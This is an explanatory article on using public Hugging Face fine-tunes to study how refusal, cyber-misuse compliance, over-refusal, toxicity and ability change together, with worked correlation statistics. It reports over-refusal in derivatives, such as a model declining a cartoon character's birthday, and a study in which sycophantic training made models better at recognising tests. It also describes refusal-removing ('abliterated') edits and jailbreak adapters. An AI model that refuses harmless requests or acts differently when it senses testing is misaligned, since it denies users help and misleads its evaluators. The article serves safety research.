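# Public fine-tunes on model hubs as evidence of which AI traits change together

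## What are public derivative models, and why study them as a population?

A large language model produces text by running its input through billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on large amounts of text. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, while others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. An open-weight release provides less than an open-source one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the recipe for its training data.

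People who download an open-weight model often change it and publish the new version on a model hub, a public site where users upload and download models. The largest hub is Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of its download records, reports that it has been the main global platform for open-weight models since 2019. A model made from another model is called a derivative. Because very many derivatives descend from the same few ancestors, researchers can test them side by side to see which traits differ together, such as whether the versions that refuse fewer harmful requests are also more toxic or worse at mathematics. So far, though, most of the large data sets measure skill, and there is little direct evidence on dispositions such as refusal.

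### Four ways to make a derivative

A family usually starts from a base model, which has been pretrained to continue text but not yet trained to follow instructions. Its developer normally also releases an instruct model, a version trained to follow instructions and usually to refuse harmful requests, and outsiders build on both models.

A fine-tune is an existing model trained further on new data, such as medical questions or role-play dialogues. An adapter has a similar effect but takes fewer computing resources to train, because its maker leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small additional set. The maker publishes only that set, which users load on top of the original model. A merge combines the parameters of two or more models, often by averaging them, and needs no further training. A quantized copy is the same model stored at lower numerical precision (four bits per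 parameter instead of sixteen, for example) so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Its maker generally hopes that the behaviour will stay the same.

Uploaders can describe a model on a text page called a model card and add short machine-readable labels. One label can name the model's parent and the kind of derivation. Following these labels from child to parent gives a model tree, which is a base model with all its recorded descendants. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) reconstructed these trees for all of Hugging Face in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. One of the smaller trees begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models in five generations.

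IBM's Granite model has eighteen children, of which five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, and one has many more than the other. The remaining 128 of Granite's 146 derivatives all descend from these two, so they started from whatever changes the two uploaders made. A researcher who tested the whole tree would have results for 147 models but far fewer than 147 independent cases. Merges have more than one parent, so a family that includes them is not strictly a tree, though Laufer and colleagues found merges to be considerably rarer than the other kinds of derivative.

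The 2025 census covered 1.86 million models. In autumn 2026, Hugging Face's own listing, *Models*, contained 3,192,960. That total includes image generators, speech systems and many other kinds of models, so it is higher than the number of language models, although text generation was the most common task in the census.

A few families account for a large part of the derivatives. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August 2026 report, which counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and 82,506 of Google's models. Ratios in the same report imply about 32,000 for Meta's Llama. By 1 December the Qwen figure had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the hub's autumn survey. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba itself claimed more than 300,000. Different definitions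 of a derivative may explain some of the gap. The hub's records also omit any derivative that its maker never uploaded there, or uploaded without naming a parent model.

### Traits and correlations

A trait is a measurable tendency or ability of a model, such as its refusal rate or its mathematics score. (Laufer and colleagues use the word for the entries in a model's labels, such as licence, language and task, so their finding that sibling models resemble each other more than they resemble their parent concerns paperwork and not behaviour.) Trait covariation is the tendency of two traits to differ together across a set of models. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, r. If model m scores xₘ on one trait and yₘ on the other, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models, then

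r = Σ(xₘ − x̄)(yₘ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xₘ − x̄)² · Σ(yₘ − ȳ)²]

The numerator is positive when models that are above average on one trait tend to be above average on the other. The denominator rescales the result so that r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation.

Suppose a school finds a negative correlation between private tutoring and marks, with tutored pupils getting lower marks than the rest. This is probably because parents hire tutors for children who are already falling behind, rather than because tutoring does harm. The earlier difficulty is a confounder, something that influences both of the quantities being compared and so creates a correlation between them. The school's study is observational, meaning that the school recorded who had a tutor but didn't decide who got one. If it had assigned tutors at random, the two groups would have been alike on average in every other respect,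 and the difference in marks would have measured the effect of tutoring.

### What the hub offers, and the problem with it

Public derivatives are attractive mostly because of their cost. Somebody has already paid to train every fine-tune on the hub, so a researcher pays only for testing. The August report put the number of new Qwen derivatives at 180 to 210 a day through the first seven months of 2026. A laboratory that produced one derivative a day would need more than 400 years to match the total number of Qwen derivatives as of that month. This comparison overstates the hub's advantage, because many of those uploads are quantized copies that involved no new training, but the gap would remain very large even after a large deduction for them.

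The variety of public fine-tunes matters at least as much as their number. A laboratory experiment on fine-tuning typically varies one or two things and holds the rest fixed, while uploaders vary nearly everything, including the parent model, data, training method, training length and intended use. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users in 2025. If two traits changed together across hundreds of fine-tunes made independently with different data, it would be hard to attribute the pattern to a quirk of one dataset or training script.

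Nobody assigned these training runs at random. The same person chooses the data and the parent model and decides whether to publish the result, all for the same reasons. For example, on the first page of the hub's trending list in autumn 2026, four of the thirty models had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names ("abliterated" is users' jargon for a model edited so that it stops refusing). One of the four, a Qwen derivative, also had "NEO-CODER-MAX" in its name, which suggests that its maker wanted both fewer refusals and better programming. If there are enough uploads like that one, refusal rates will correlate with programming scores even if neither affects the other.

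A correlation between compliance and coding skill in public fine-tunes could have several sources. One is entanglement, a link inside the model by which training one trait also shifts the other. Another is bundled data, where the training set contained both programming exercises and willing answers to requests that the parent model would have refused, so both traits shifted without any internal link. A third is selection bias. Uploaders may have tried many versions and published only those that were both compliant and good at code, in which case the models available for study are not a fair sample of those that were made.

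Much of the interest lies in distinguishing entanglement from other reasons that traits change together. A developer can separate traits that are only bundled in the training data by editing that data. When traits are entangled, the developer has to expect the second to change whenever the first does, even in training runs where nobody was thinking about the second.

### Where the approach came from

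The practice of studying models as a population comes from psychology. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, with typical correlations of 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists have long used factor analysis to summarise such patterns with a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations among many tests. A test's loading on a factor measures how closely its scores follow that factor.

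*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied this to published results for 29 language models on 27 tasks from the HELM benchmark collection. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors explained 82% of the variation. The paper interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Instruction-trained models scored higher on the reasoning factor (r = 0.44) and lower on language modelling (r = −0.50). This was an early hint that a single training step might push two traits in opposite directions, but the instruction-trained models also differed from the others in maker and release date. With only 29 models, the estimates are also uncertain, and the 95% interval for the reasoning correlation runs from 0.11 to 0.69.

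Two of the tasks in the same study, one on social bias and one on truthfulness, come close to measuring dispositions, but both loaded heavily on the reasoning factor. Burnell and colleagues suggest that to do well on these tasks, a model has to use reasoning to reject a tempting wrong answer. If that is right, a test that seems to measure character can largely measure ability.

The models in that study were mostly companies' own releases, many of them closed. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, instead collected scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face. Many were slight variations of one another, so they removed near-duplicates by clustering, then dropped models that had the same number of parameters and a very similar name, which left 591. Two less drastic reductions, to 2,415 and 1,599 models, gave much the same results.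 Scores on twelve tests of mathematics, knowledge, reading and reasoning were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40 to 50% in people. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, which had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters.

The correlations exceed the human figures partly because several of the tests have a thousand or more questions, so noise weakens the correlations very little. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the six tests with 52 or fewer questions, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still well above the human range.

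Public models have also been used to fit scaling laws, which are formulas that relate the computation spent on training a model to its later performance. Fitting one normally means training a series of models of increasing size, which most researchers cannot afford. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used about 100 existing public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They began with 77 base models from 21 families and applied principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sums of test scores, called components, that vary most across models. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together about 97%.

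They then treated these few components as a model's underlying capabilities, S, and proposed that within a family f

Sₘ ≈ θf · log Cₘ + νf

where Cₘ is the computation that went into training model m. The constants θf and νf belong to the family and express how efficiently its developer turned computation into capability. A further equation, common to all families, predicts performance on a harder task from S. The fit was good. Within each family a straight line explained over 90% of the variation in the first component, and the method predicted how GPT-4 would do at multi-step tasks from models weaker than GPT-3.5.

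Ruan and colleagues needed only stable correlations to make predictions. A forecast of GPT-4's score can be right without anyone knowing why programming tests and agent tests go together. Stable correlations are not enough to study trait covariation, which concerns what would happen to one trait if somebody deliberately trained the other. Ruan and colleagues also left instruction-trained models out of their main analysis to avoid the complications that such training brings, which are what a study of derivatives examines.

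Studies from 2026 still find a general factor, with some signs that it may be weakening. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a single general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one component explained 90% of the variation on five tests among 19 models. On a slightly different set of four tests, the share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 and 64% for those from September 2024 onward. The later group has only four models, so this is at most weak evidence of a decline. Krakauer also notes a confounder that affects all of this research. Early models do badly on everything and late ones do well on everything, so a sample that spans several years will show strong correlations for that reason alone.

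All five studies measured abilities almost exclusively, but their general factor also matters for studying dispositions. When a population has one strong ability factor, any two traits that depend on ability will correlate, whether or not training one changes the other. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the average test loaded 0.81 on the general factor, so two average tests would correlate at about 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.66 through that factor alone, most of the 0.73 they observed.

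Unlike unrelated models, derivatives let a researcher partly correct for general ability by computing each model's change from parent, which is its score on a trait minus its parent's score. If the parent refuses 90% of harmful requests and the fine-tune refuses 60%, the change is −30 percentage points. IBM's five direct fine-tunes in the Granite tree would give five such differences on every trait, and the ability they all inherited from Granite would largely cancel out. If fine-tuning made a model better or worse at everything, that general shift would still affect the comparison.

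## Which behaviours have been seen to change together in public fine-tunes?

Researchers have tested the behaviour of models uploaded by other people only a few times, covering a few dozen derivatives in all. The broadest audit so far is in *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026). The paper mainly proposes a patch that makes derivatives refuse more harmful requests, but it first measures how far existing uploads differ from the instruct models that Meta and Alibaba released.

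### Twelve small derivatives on four scales

The main panel contains 14 models: nine from Llama 3.2 with about one billion parameters each, and five from Qwen3 with 1.7 billion each. In each lineage, one model is the developer's instruct version, which is the baseline for the other eight Llama models or four Qwen models. Han and Takahashi picked them by hand from uploads with informative model cards, so they are not a random sample of the hub.

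The tests came from 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts, of which about 40% counted towards the published scores (the rest went into building the patch). Han and Takahashi grouped the benchmarks into four axes:

- Safety: harmful requests, including attempts to trick the model into complying.
- Cyber misuse: requests for help with attacks on computer systems.
- Over-refusal: harmless requests that sound dangerous, or that a nervous model might decline.
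- General ability: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and BIG-bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

The safety and cyber scores are the percentage of harmful requests the model did not comply with. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless requests it did not refuse, and the general ability score is its percentage accuracy. Higher is better on every axis. A model that refused everything would score 100 for safety and 0 for over-refusal. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote.

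The table gives each model's score minus that of the instruct model in its lineage, in percentage points.

| Model and stated purpose | Safety | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2 1B** | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B (Meta's base model) | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (content safety) | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| APIGen-FC (writing calls to software tools) | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
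| Instruct-v2-FC (tool calls) | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| Abliterated (refusal removal) | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| code-instruct (programming) | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (step-by-step answers) | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent (assessing cyber threats) | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Mean | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| **Qwen3 1.7B** | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder (programming) | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
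| DynaGuard (checking text against rules) | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| hh_harmful (trained on harmful dialogues) | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (tool calls) | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |
| Mean | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |

General ability fell by a little over nine points on average in both lineages. It also fell in all eight derivatives of the two larger panels, so none of the twenty models beat its instruct counterpart. This is the most consistent result in the audit, but it's hard to interpret in the small Llama models. Their instruct model scored only 16.9, below the 25% or so expected from guessing on MMLU's four-option questions, and Han and Takahashi call this axis a weak measure at that size. Some of the loss probably comes from a change in how the models respond. For example, when asked to divide one decimal number by another, Instruct-v2-FC replied that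 it couldn't answer because the query involved mathematical operations.

Over-refusal rose in all four Qwen derivatives, which refused harmless requests 20 points more often on average than their instruct model. The average for the Llama derivatives fell by 2.6 points, but three models account for that fall, and the other five refused slightly more. The largest change was in Qwen3-1.7B-FC, which said it could not provide the birthday of Pikachu, a cartoon character. This model also refused harmful requests 18 points more often, so it seems to have become more likely to refuse in general, rather than better at judging what is harmful.

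### Larger models, and labels that mislead

Han and Takahashi repeated the audit on four derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B and four of Qwen3.5 27B. Mean general ability fell by 13.4 points among the 8B derivatives and 8.5 among the 27B ones. The 27B figure is more reliable because the instruct model started at 51.4, but the losses behind it varied widely. A pruned and retrained programming model lost 20.9 points, a jailbreak adapter lost 10.5, and the other two lost 2.4 and 0.1. Mean safety rose by 1.4 points at 8B and fell by 2.3 at 27B.

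Across the four panels, makers of four derivatives had set out to remove refusals. If they had succeeded in the obvious way, their models would comply with more harmful requests and also refuse fewer harmless ones. None of the four did both:

- The small abliterated Llama lost only 1.9 points of safety and refused slightly more harmless requests.
- The abliterated 27B Qwen lost 6.4 points of safety and 7.0 on cyber misuse, but its over-refusal also worsened by 5.2.
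- The 27B jailbreak adapter left safety almost unchanged, while over-refusal worsened by 7.5.
- The uncensored 8B Llama eased by 4.4 points on over-refusal and lost 6.1 on cyber misuse, yet its safety score rose by 3.8.

The test conditions may have hidden part of the effect. Before each conversation, every model received the same instruction (a system prompt) to refuse unsafe requests politely. A model modified to stop refusing may still refuse when told to, so Han and Takahashi's numbers could differ from what a user would see without that instruction.

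One uploader trained both Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B, models from different companies, on the same collection of harmful dialogues. Their over-refusal scores fell by 18.6 and 19.8 points respectively. Both also declined a test request for a message encouraging teenagers to take drugs. A likely explanation is that the collection contains many refusals, in which case the data would account for the shared shift without any internal link between traits.

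Guardrail models raise a different problem because they classify text instead of chatting. DynaGuard called the same drug request a clear violation, then answered "No". Most of the judges recorded this as a successful attack. DynaGuard's 23-point fall on over-refusal may likewise reflect its unusual output format as much as any reluctance to help.

### Do safety and cyber misuse change together?

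Han and Takahashi do not report correlations between the axes. The correlations in this part were calculated for this reference from their table, using the unrounded changes.

Take the eight Llama models. The mean change is −4.89 points on safety and −4.83 on cyber misuse. Meta's base model changed by −17.47 and −34.54, so it lies 12.58 and 29.71 points below those means, and the product of the two deviations is 373.7. Adding up the products for all eight models gives 863.5. The squared deviations sum to 402.7 for safety and 2,345.1 for cyber misuse, so

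r = 863.5 / √(402.7 × 2,345.1) = 0.89

One of the eight models, Meta's base model, is not a fine-tune of the instruct model, because the instruct model descends from it. Han and Takahashi included it to see whether their patch would work on a model without instruction training. The correlation would be very strong if all eight models were fine-tunes of the instruct model.

Aegis-SFT-DPO has the same problem. Han and Takahashi list its training method and data but not its parent model. Its model card, *Llama-3.2-1B-Aegis-SFT-DPO*, lists the base model as the parent and gives the training set size as 500 examples. Without these two models, the correlation drops to 0.36.

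Code-instruct belongs with the base model and Aegis. Its uploader also started from the base model and trained it on 10,000 programming examples, according to a hosting company's summary of its card, *llama-3.2-1b-code-instruct* (2025). The weights are consistent with the cards for Aegis and code-instruct. Han and Takahashi measured how far one block of parameters in each model had moved from the instruct version. It had moved 18.3% in the base model, Aegis and code-instruct, and between 0.9% and 3.8% in the other five models. Aegis was almost bound to match the base model on this measure, because its maker's adapter changed only other parts of the network.

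Removing code-instruct as well leaves five models, with a correlation of 0.30. The positive correlation depends on Vikhr-Instruct, which improved on both axes. Removing only Vikhr from the six-model set changes the correlation from 0.36 to −0.12. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.36 in six models runs from about −0.64 to 0.91, so the data are compatible with almost any relationship.

The choice of parent model also changes the averages. Among the five models that descend from instruct, mean safety fell by 0.9 points instead of 4.9, and the mean change on cyber misuse was a gain of 5.6 points instead of a loss of 4.8. Most of what looks like fine-tuners eroding Llama's safety is the difference between Meta's base and instruct models, counted three times.

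The correction reverses the result for Aegis. Compared with its actual parent, Aegis gained 3.3 points on safety and 4.6 on cyber misuse, and refused harmless requests 4.3 points more often. These are small shifts in the directions expected from a little safety training. Comparing it with the instruct model instead made content-safety training seem to lower its safety score by 14 points.

More surprisingly, Code-instruct gained 14.4 points on safety and 32.4 on cyber misuse over the base model after training only on programming exercises. The exercises may have taught it to follow instructions, including the system prompt's instruction to refuse. The judges may also have been generous. They sometimes counted an answer as refusing a cyber request even though it began by describing the attack, and Han and Takahashi list Code-instruct among the models where this happened. CyberXP_Agent, which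 gained 16 points on cyber misuse, is on the same list.

The same calculation for every panel gives the following correlations. A negative number in the over-refusal column means models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

| Panel | Models | Safety and cyber misuse | Safety and over-refusal | Safety and general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, all | 8 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
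| Llama 3.2 1B, trained from instruct | 5 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4 | 0.87 | −0.96 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 0.61 | −0.62 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

With four or five models a row, no single figure here means much. Still, safety and cyber misuse correlate positively in every row, as do safety and general ability, though in the larger panels the link with ability is slight. Safety and over-refusal have no constant relationship. In the small Qwen models they trade off almost perfectly, as if fine-tuning had turned a single dial that controls how readily the model refuses anything. In the 27B models the sign is the opposite. (Pooling the lineages would give more models per correlation, but it would also mix differences between families with differences within them.)

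The 8B panel may contain another model with the wrong parent. The weights of the fine-tune trained on harmful dialogues differ from the instruct model's by 5.5%, while those of the other three differ by 0.3% or less. *Llama-3.2-3B_hh_harmful* (2025), a hosting company's page about a smaller model from the same uploader, lists a base model as the parent. If the 8B version also came from a base model, its losses of 31 points in ability and 22 points on cyber misuse would be weak evidence of what the harmful dialogues changed.

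Safety and cyber misuse may also correlate because their benchmarks largely measure the same thing, refusal, on requests about different subjects. For three of the five safety benchmarks and four of the five cyber benchmarks, the judges had the same instructions and saw only the model's response, which they checked for refusal. A correlation between the two axes is therefore weaker evidence of a link between separate traits than a correlation between, for example, refusal and honesty would be.

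### How reliable are the judges?

Han and Takahashi checked their three judges on 275,966 answers from patched versions of the models. All three agreed on 22.4% of the answers, below the 25% expected from three random guesses at a two-way choice. An additional outside judge matched the majority on 95.4% of a sample of MMLU answers and 79.2% for HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, but only 52.5% for CySecBench, one of the cyber benchmarks.

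Random errors of this kind would partly cancel over thousands of prompts, but consistent differences between judges would not, and these were large. On the small Qwen models, the patch raised safety by 3.5 points according to the majority, but lowered it by 22 points according to the Gemma judge alone, based on the same answers. Han and Takahashi therefore rely only on the direction of the differences they measured, not the size. The results on general ability are least affected by this problem because each question has a known answer.

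### Does a change inside the model predict the change in behaviour?

If traits are entangled, some internal quantity should connect them. An obvious candidate is the refusal direction, a vector that researchers compute by giving a model harmful and harmless prompts, averaging its internal activations for each group, and subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one. Earlier experiments showed that erasing this direction makes chat models stop refusing.

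Han and Takahashi extracted this vector r from each instruct model and each derivative, and measured the similarity of the two as a cosine:

X = cos(r_instruct, r_derivative)

A cosine of 1 means that the refusal direction has not moved, and 0 means that the directions before and after fine-tuning are unrelated. The rank correlation between this cosine and the average loss over the four axes was −0.23 across the twelve small models and −0.45 within Llama. Across all twenty models, it was no stronger than about 0.3, positive or negative. Drift in the refusal direction was thus only weakly associated with degradation. For example, Sushi-Coder kept a cosine of 0.97 but had one of the largest overall losses, 13.8 points.

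The Llama figure again depends on the models with the wrong parent. Aegis, the base model and code-instruct have cosines of 0.18, 0.40 and 0.41, while the five true descendants of instruct have cosines from 0.86 to 1.00. There is no visible pattern among those five. The two that improved overall have cosines of 0.86 and 0.98, and the two that lost most have 0.88 and 0.98.

An average that gives half its weight to over-refusal and general ability is hard to predict from a measure of refusal. Against the loss of safety alone, the rank correlation in the eight small Llama models is −0.83 (again calculated from the published figures), so more drift went with less safety. In the four small Qwen models it is +0.80, because Qwen3-1.7B-FC drifted furthest and became much safer. The cosine measures how far the direction has turned, but not whether the model now refuses more or less. It also depends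 on technical choices, since reading the activations at a different layer or position changed X by about 0.5 for several models. None of this rules out entanglement through refusal, but the cosine alone doesn't show how behaviour changed.

### Toxicity in popular derivatives

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tested how fine-tuning affects toxicity, the tendency to produce hateful or abusive text. They gave 2,400 prompts to small models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. They chose 1,000 prompts that were already severely toxic, drew another 1,000 at random from the same collection, and added 400 about race, gender, age and religion. They used an automatic classifier to flag toxic continuations.

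Researchers tested two popular third-party derivatives of each of six instruct models, excluding quantized copies. Because they chose popular models, many of the derivatives were ones trained for another language or to remove refusals.

| Instruct model | Its toxicity | Derivatives and their toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 6.3% | chat_uncensored 10.0%, guanaco 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.1% | Chinese-Chat 5.5%, SauerkrautLM (German) 4.0% |
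| Gemma-2B-IT | 1.1% | SFT-D1_chosen-orca 6.7%, customer-support 2.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 0.6% | abliterated 0.8%, EZO-Common-T2 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.5% | Moxoff-ORPO 10.0%, alpaca-style 3.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.9% | ITA (Italian) 4.8%, Borea-Jp (Japanese) 3.6% |

Toxicity rose in eight of the twelve derivatives and fell by at most 0.3 points in the other four. The two models with refusals removed are the closest the literature comes to testing whether uncensored uploads are also more toxic. Toxicity rose by 3.7 points in the uncensored Llama 2 but by only 0.2 in the abliterated Gemma 2. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that different training data might explain the difference, but the model cards had too little detail to check this. The largest increases were in Moxoff-ORPO and SFT-D1_chosen-orca, neither of which is advertised as uncensored.

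Many of the smaller differences may be noise. Hawkins and colleagues found no credible difference in overall toxicity between Llama 3.1 and its two derivatives, one German and one Chinese. On the severely toxic prompts, the German model scored credibly lower than the parent (5.7% against 7.2%) and the Chinese model credibly higher (10.2%). Training a model for another language does not seem to change toxicity in a consistent direction. None of the twelve model cards disclosed a safety evaluation, so a user could not have told from the card whether a model was more or less toxic than its parent.

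The study measured only toxicity, so it cannot show which traits change together. For a controlled comparison, Hawkins and colleagues trained all six instruct models themselves on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. Toxicity ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% in the parent models and from 5.8% to 8.8% after training. The least toxic parents therefore changed most, with Gemma-2B-IT rising from 1.1% to 8.8%.

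The models may have forgotten their developers' safety training and slid back towards their base models, but that can't fully explain the pattern, because Gemma's base model scored only 5.0%. The pattern fits somewhat better with the new data moving the models towards a common level. Under either explanation, how much a public derivative changes from its parent depends partly on how low the parent started, even when the training data are identical.

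### Would the same fine-tune score the same twice?

Uploaders usually publish one training run. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how much a safety score depends on the luck of that run. They did not use strangers' models. Instead they produced 150 checkpoints, which are saved states of a model during training, from Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. (Their paper describes both as instruction-tuned, though its links lead to the base versions, the same ambiguity as in the Llama panel.)

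They fine-tuned each model five times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples. They saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, and an automatic evaluator counted how many the checkpoint fulfilled.

In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four passes, the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Part of that gap comes from the test itself, because the models' responses were generated with some randomness. Repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores, and the spread was generally wider after fine-tuning. Compliance with unsafe requests rose substantially in every combination of model and ordinary dataset, though the size of the increase varied.

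Nine points is larger than fourteen of the twenty safety changes that Han and Takahashi measured. The comparison is rough, because their scores average five benchmarks and the nine points was Fraser and colleagues' worst case. Still, if one upload loses five points of safety and its sibling loses two, a researcher has little reason to think that the uploaders' recipes caused the difference. Random variation usually weakens correlations between traits, but a training run that moved several traits at once by chance could also create one.

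Fraser and colleagues also measured whether models complied with requests for hate speech and how toxic the compliant answers were. As they trained Mistral on Dolly, the average and maximum toxicity of those answers both rose. Llama complied with more of the benchmark's unsafe requests as training went on, but its compliant answers to the hate-speech prompts stayed about as toxic as before. In one example, Llama fulfilled a hateful request with an essentially harmless text, while Mistral's answer to the same request was highly toxic. Evidently, whether compliance and toxicity rise together depends on the model.

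In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama on the Dolly dataset with the human-written answers replaced by Llama's own. Compliance with unsafe requests rose far less than it had with the human-written answers. The training procedure was the same, so the content of the training data must account for most of the original increase. This makes it harder to explain changes across public fine-tunes as a side effect of fine-tuning in general, and it makes each uploader's training data a more important part of the explanation.

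### Traits that nobody has audited

Public fine-tunes provide almost no evidence about traits other than refusal, toxicity and ability. No published audit seems to have tested fine-tunes uploaded by third parties for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political leaning, social bias or emergent misalignment (broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task). The UGI Leaderboard rates many public models on their willingness to answer, but it is not a controlled audit.

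Han and Takahashi's 27B panel includes ReAligned, a version of Qwen retrained for what its card describes as political re-alignment. ReAligned stayed within 2.4 points of its instruct model on all four axes. None of the fifteen benchmarks measured political opinions, so the audit doesn't show whether the retraining worked or what else changed with it.

Researchers who study these dispositions generally use models that they or the developers made. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compares five developers' base models with their instruct versions. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) makes more use of the hub. Its researchers collected records of 834,963 models from Hugging Face, including 49,982 adapters with usable configuration files, to find the most common parent models, training methods and datasets. They used these findings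 to design their own fine-tunes for tests of safety and fairness, but did not test the uploaded adapters.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment that trained several open-weight models on sycophantic data. The models generally became better at recognising when they were being tested, with statistically significant gains in three of four. Measures of misalignment, including truthfulness, deception and compliance with harmful requests, rose by less than five points. An audit of public fine-tunes could measure the same traits to see whether they also change separately when people outside the study choose the training data.

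## How much of a correlation comes from shared ancestry?

The audits described so far covered only a few dozen derivatives. The hub could easily supply a thousand fine-tunes to test, but if they all came from ten base models, they would not be a thousand independent observations, because each fine-tune starts with its base model's abilities and habits and changes only some of them.

Suppose a researcher measures two traits in a thousand fine-tunes, a hundred from each of ten base models, and fine-tuning affects neither trait. Every fine-tune would have the same two scores as its base model, so a graph of all thousand would show only ten distinct points. The researcher would have ten observations, each counted a hundred times, and any correlation between the traits would depend on how ten developers happened to train their models.

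### Effective sample size

Real fine-tunes do change, so the true amount of information lies somewhere between ten observations and a thousand. Economists have the same problem with surveys, where people from one village or state resemble each other. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a factor by which such resemblance inflates the variance of an estimate. Dividing the number of models by that factor gives an approximate effective sample size for a correlation:

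n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1) · r_x · r_y]

Here n is the number of models, m is the number per tree, and r_x and r_y are the within-tree similarities of the two traits. A similarity of 0 means that two models from the same tree are no more alike than two from different trees, and 1 means that they are identical. With n = 1,000, m = 100 and both similarities at 0.5,

n_eff = 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.25) = 1,000 / 25.75 ≈ 39

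If both similarities were 1, the formula would give 10, the number of trees. If either were 0, it would give the full 1,000.

The formula is approximate partly because Cameron and Miller state the factor for a regression slope, where r_y is the similarity of the prediction errors rather than of the trait itself. The two similarities are equal when the traits are unrelated, which is what a significance test assumes. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because none of the audits described so far reports within-tree similarities.

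If two traits are unrelated, 95% of samples of 1,000 independent models will give a correlation between −0.06 and 0.06. With 39 models, the range is −0.32 to 0.32. A correlation of 0.2 would therefore look conclusive with 1,000 models but unremarkable with 39.

Even slight similarity within a family tree matters when the tree is large. Cameron and Miller repeat an example from the economist Moulton, who analysed the earnings of 18,946 people in 49 US states. The errors within a state had a correlation of only 0.032. But because there were about 387 people per state and the predictor was the same for everyone in a state, the variance of the estimated coefficient was 13.3 times what the usual formula gave.

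Unequal tree sizes reduce the effective sample size further. Cameron and Miller's correction for unequal sizes replaces m − 1 with m − 1 + V/m, where m is now the average tree size and V is the variance of the sizes. If one of the ten trees had 550 models and the other nine had 50 each, the effective sample size would fall from 39 to about 12, and families on the hub are at least this uneven in size.

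Drawing models at random from the hub would not solve the problem of shared ancestry. Felsenstein (1985) explained why in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, using species as the example. He imagined two species that each give rise to 100 almost identical daughter species. Fifty species drawn at random from these 200 still provide information about only two, but an ordinary test will probably find a significant correlation between their traits. He also simulated 40 species in two groups of close relatives. Ordinary regression found a significant relationship, although he calculated that the data were worth about 3 independent points. A rank correlation was nearly as misleading.

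### Pooling two families

Using an effective sample size corrects a researcher's confidence in a correlation but not the correlation itself, which can be misleading when model families differ. Han and Takahashi's results for small Llama and Qwen models are an example.

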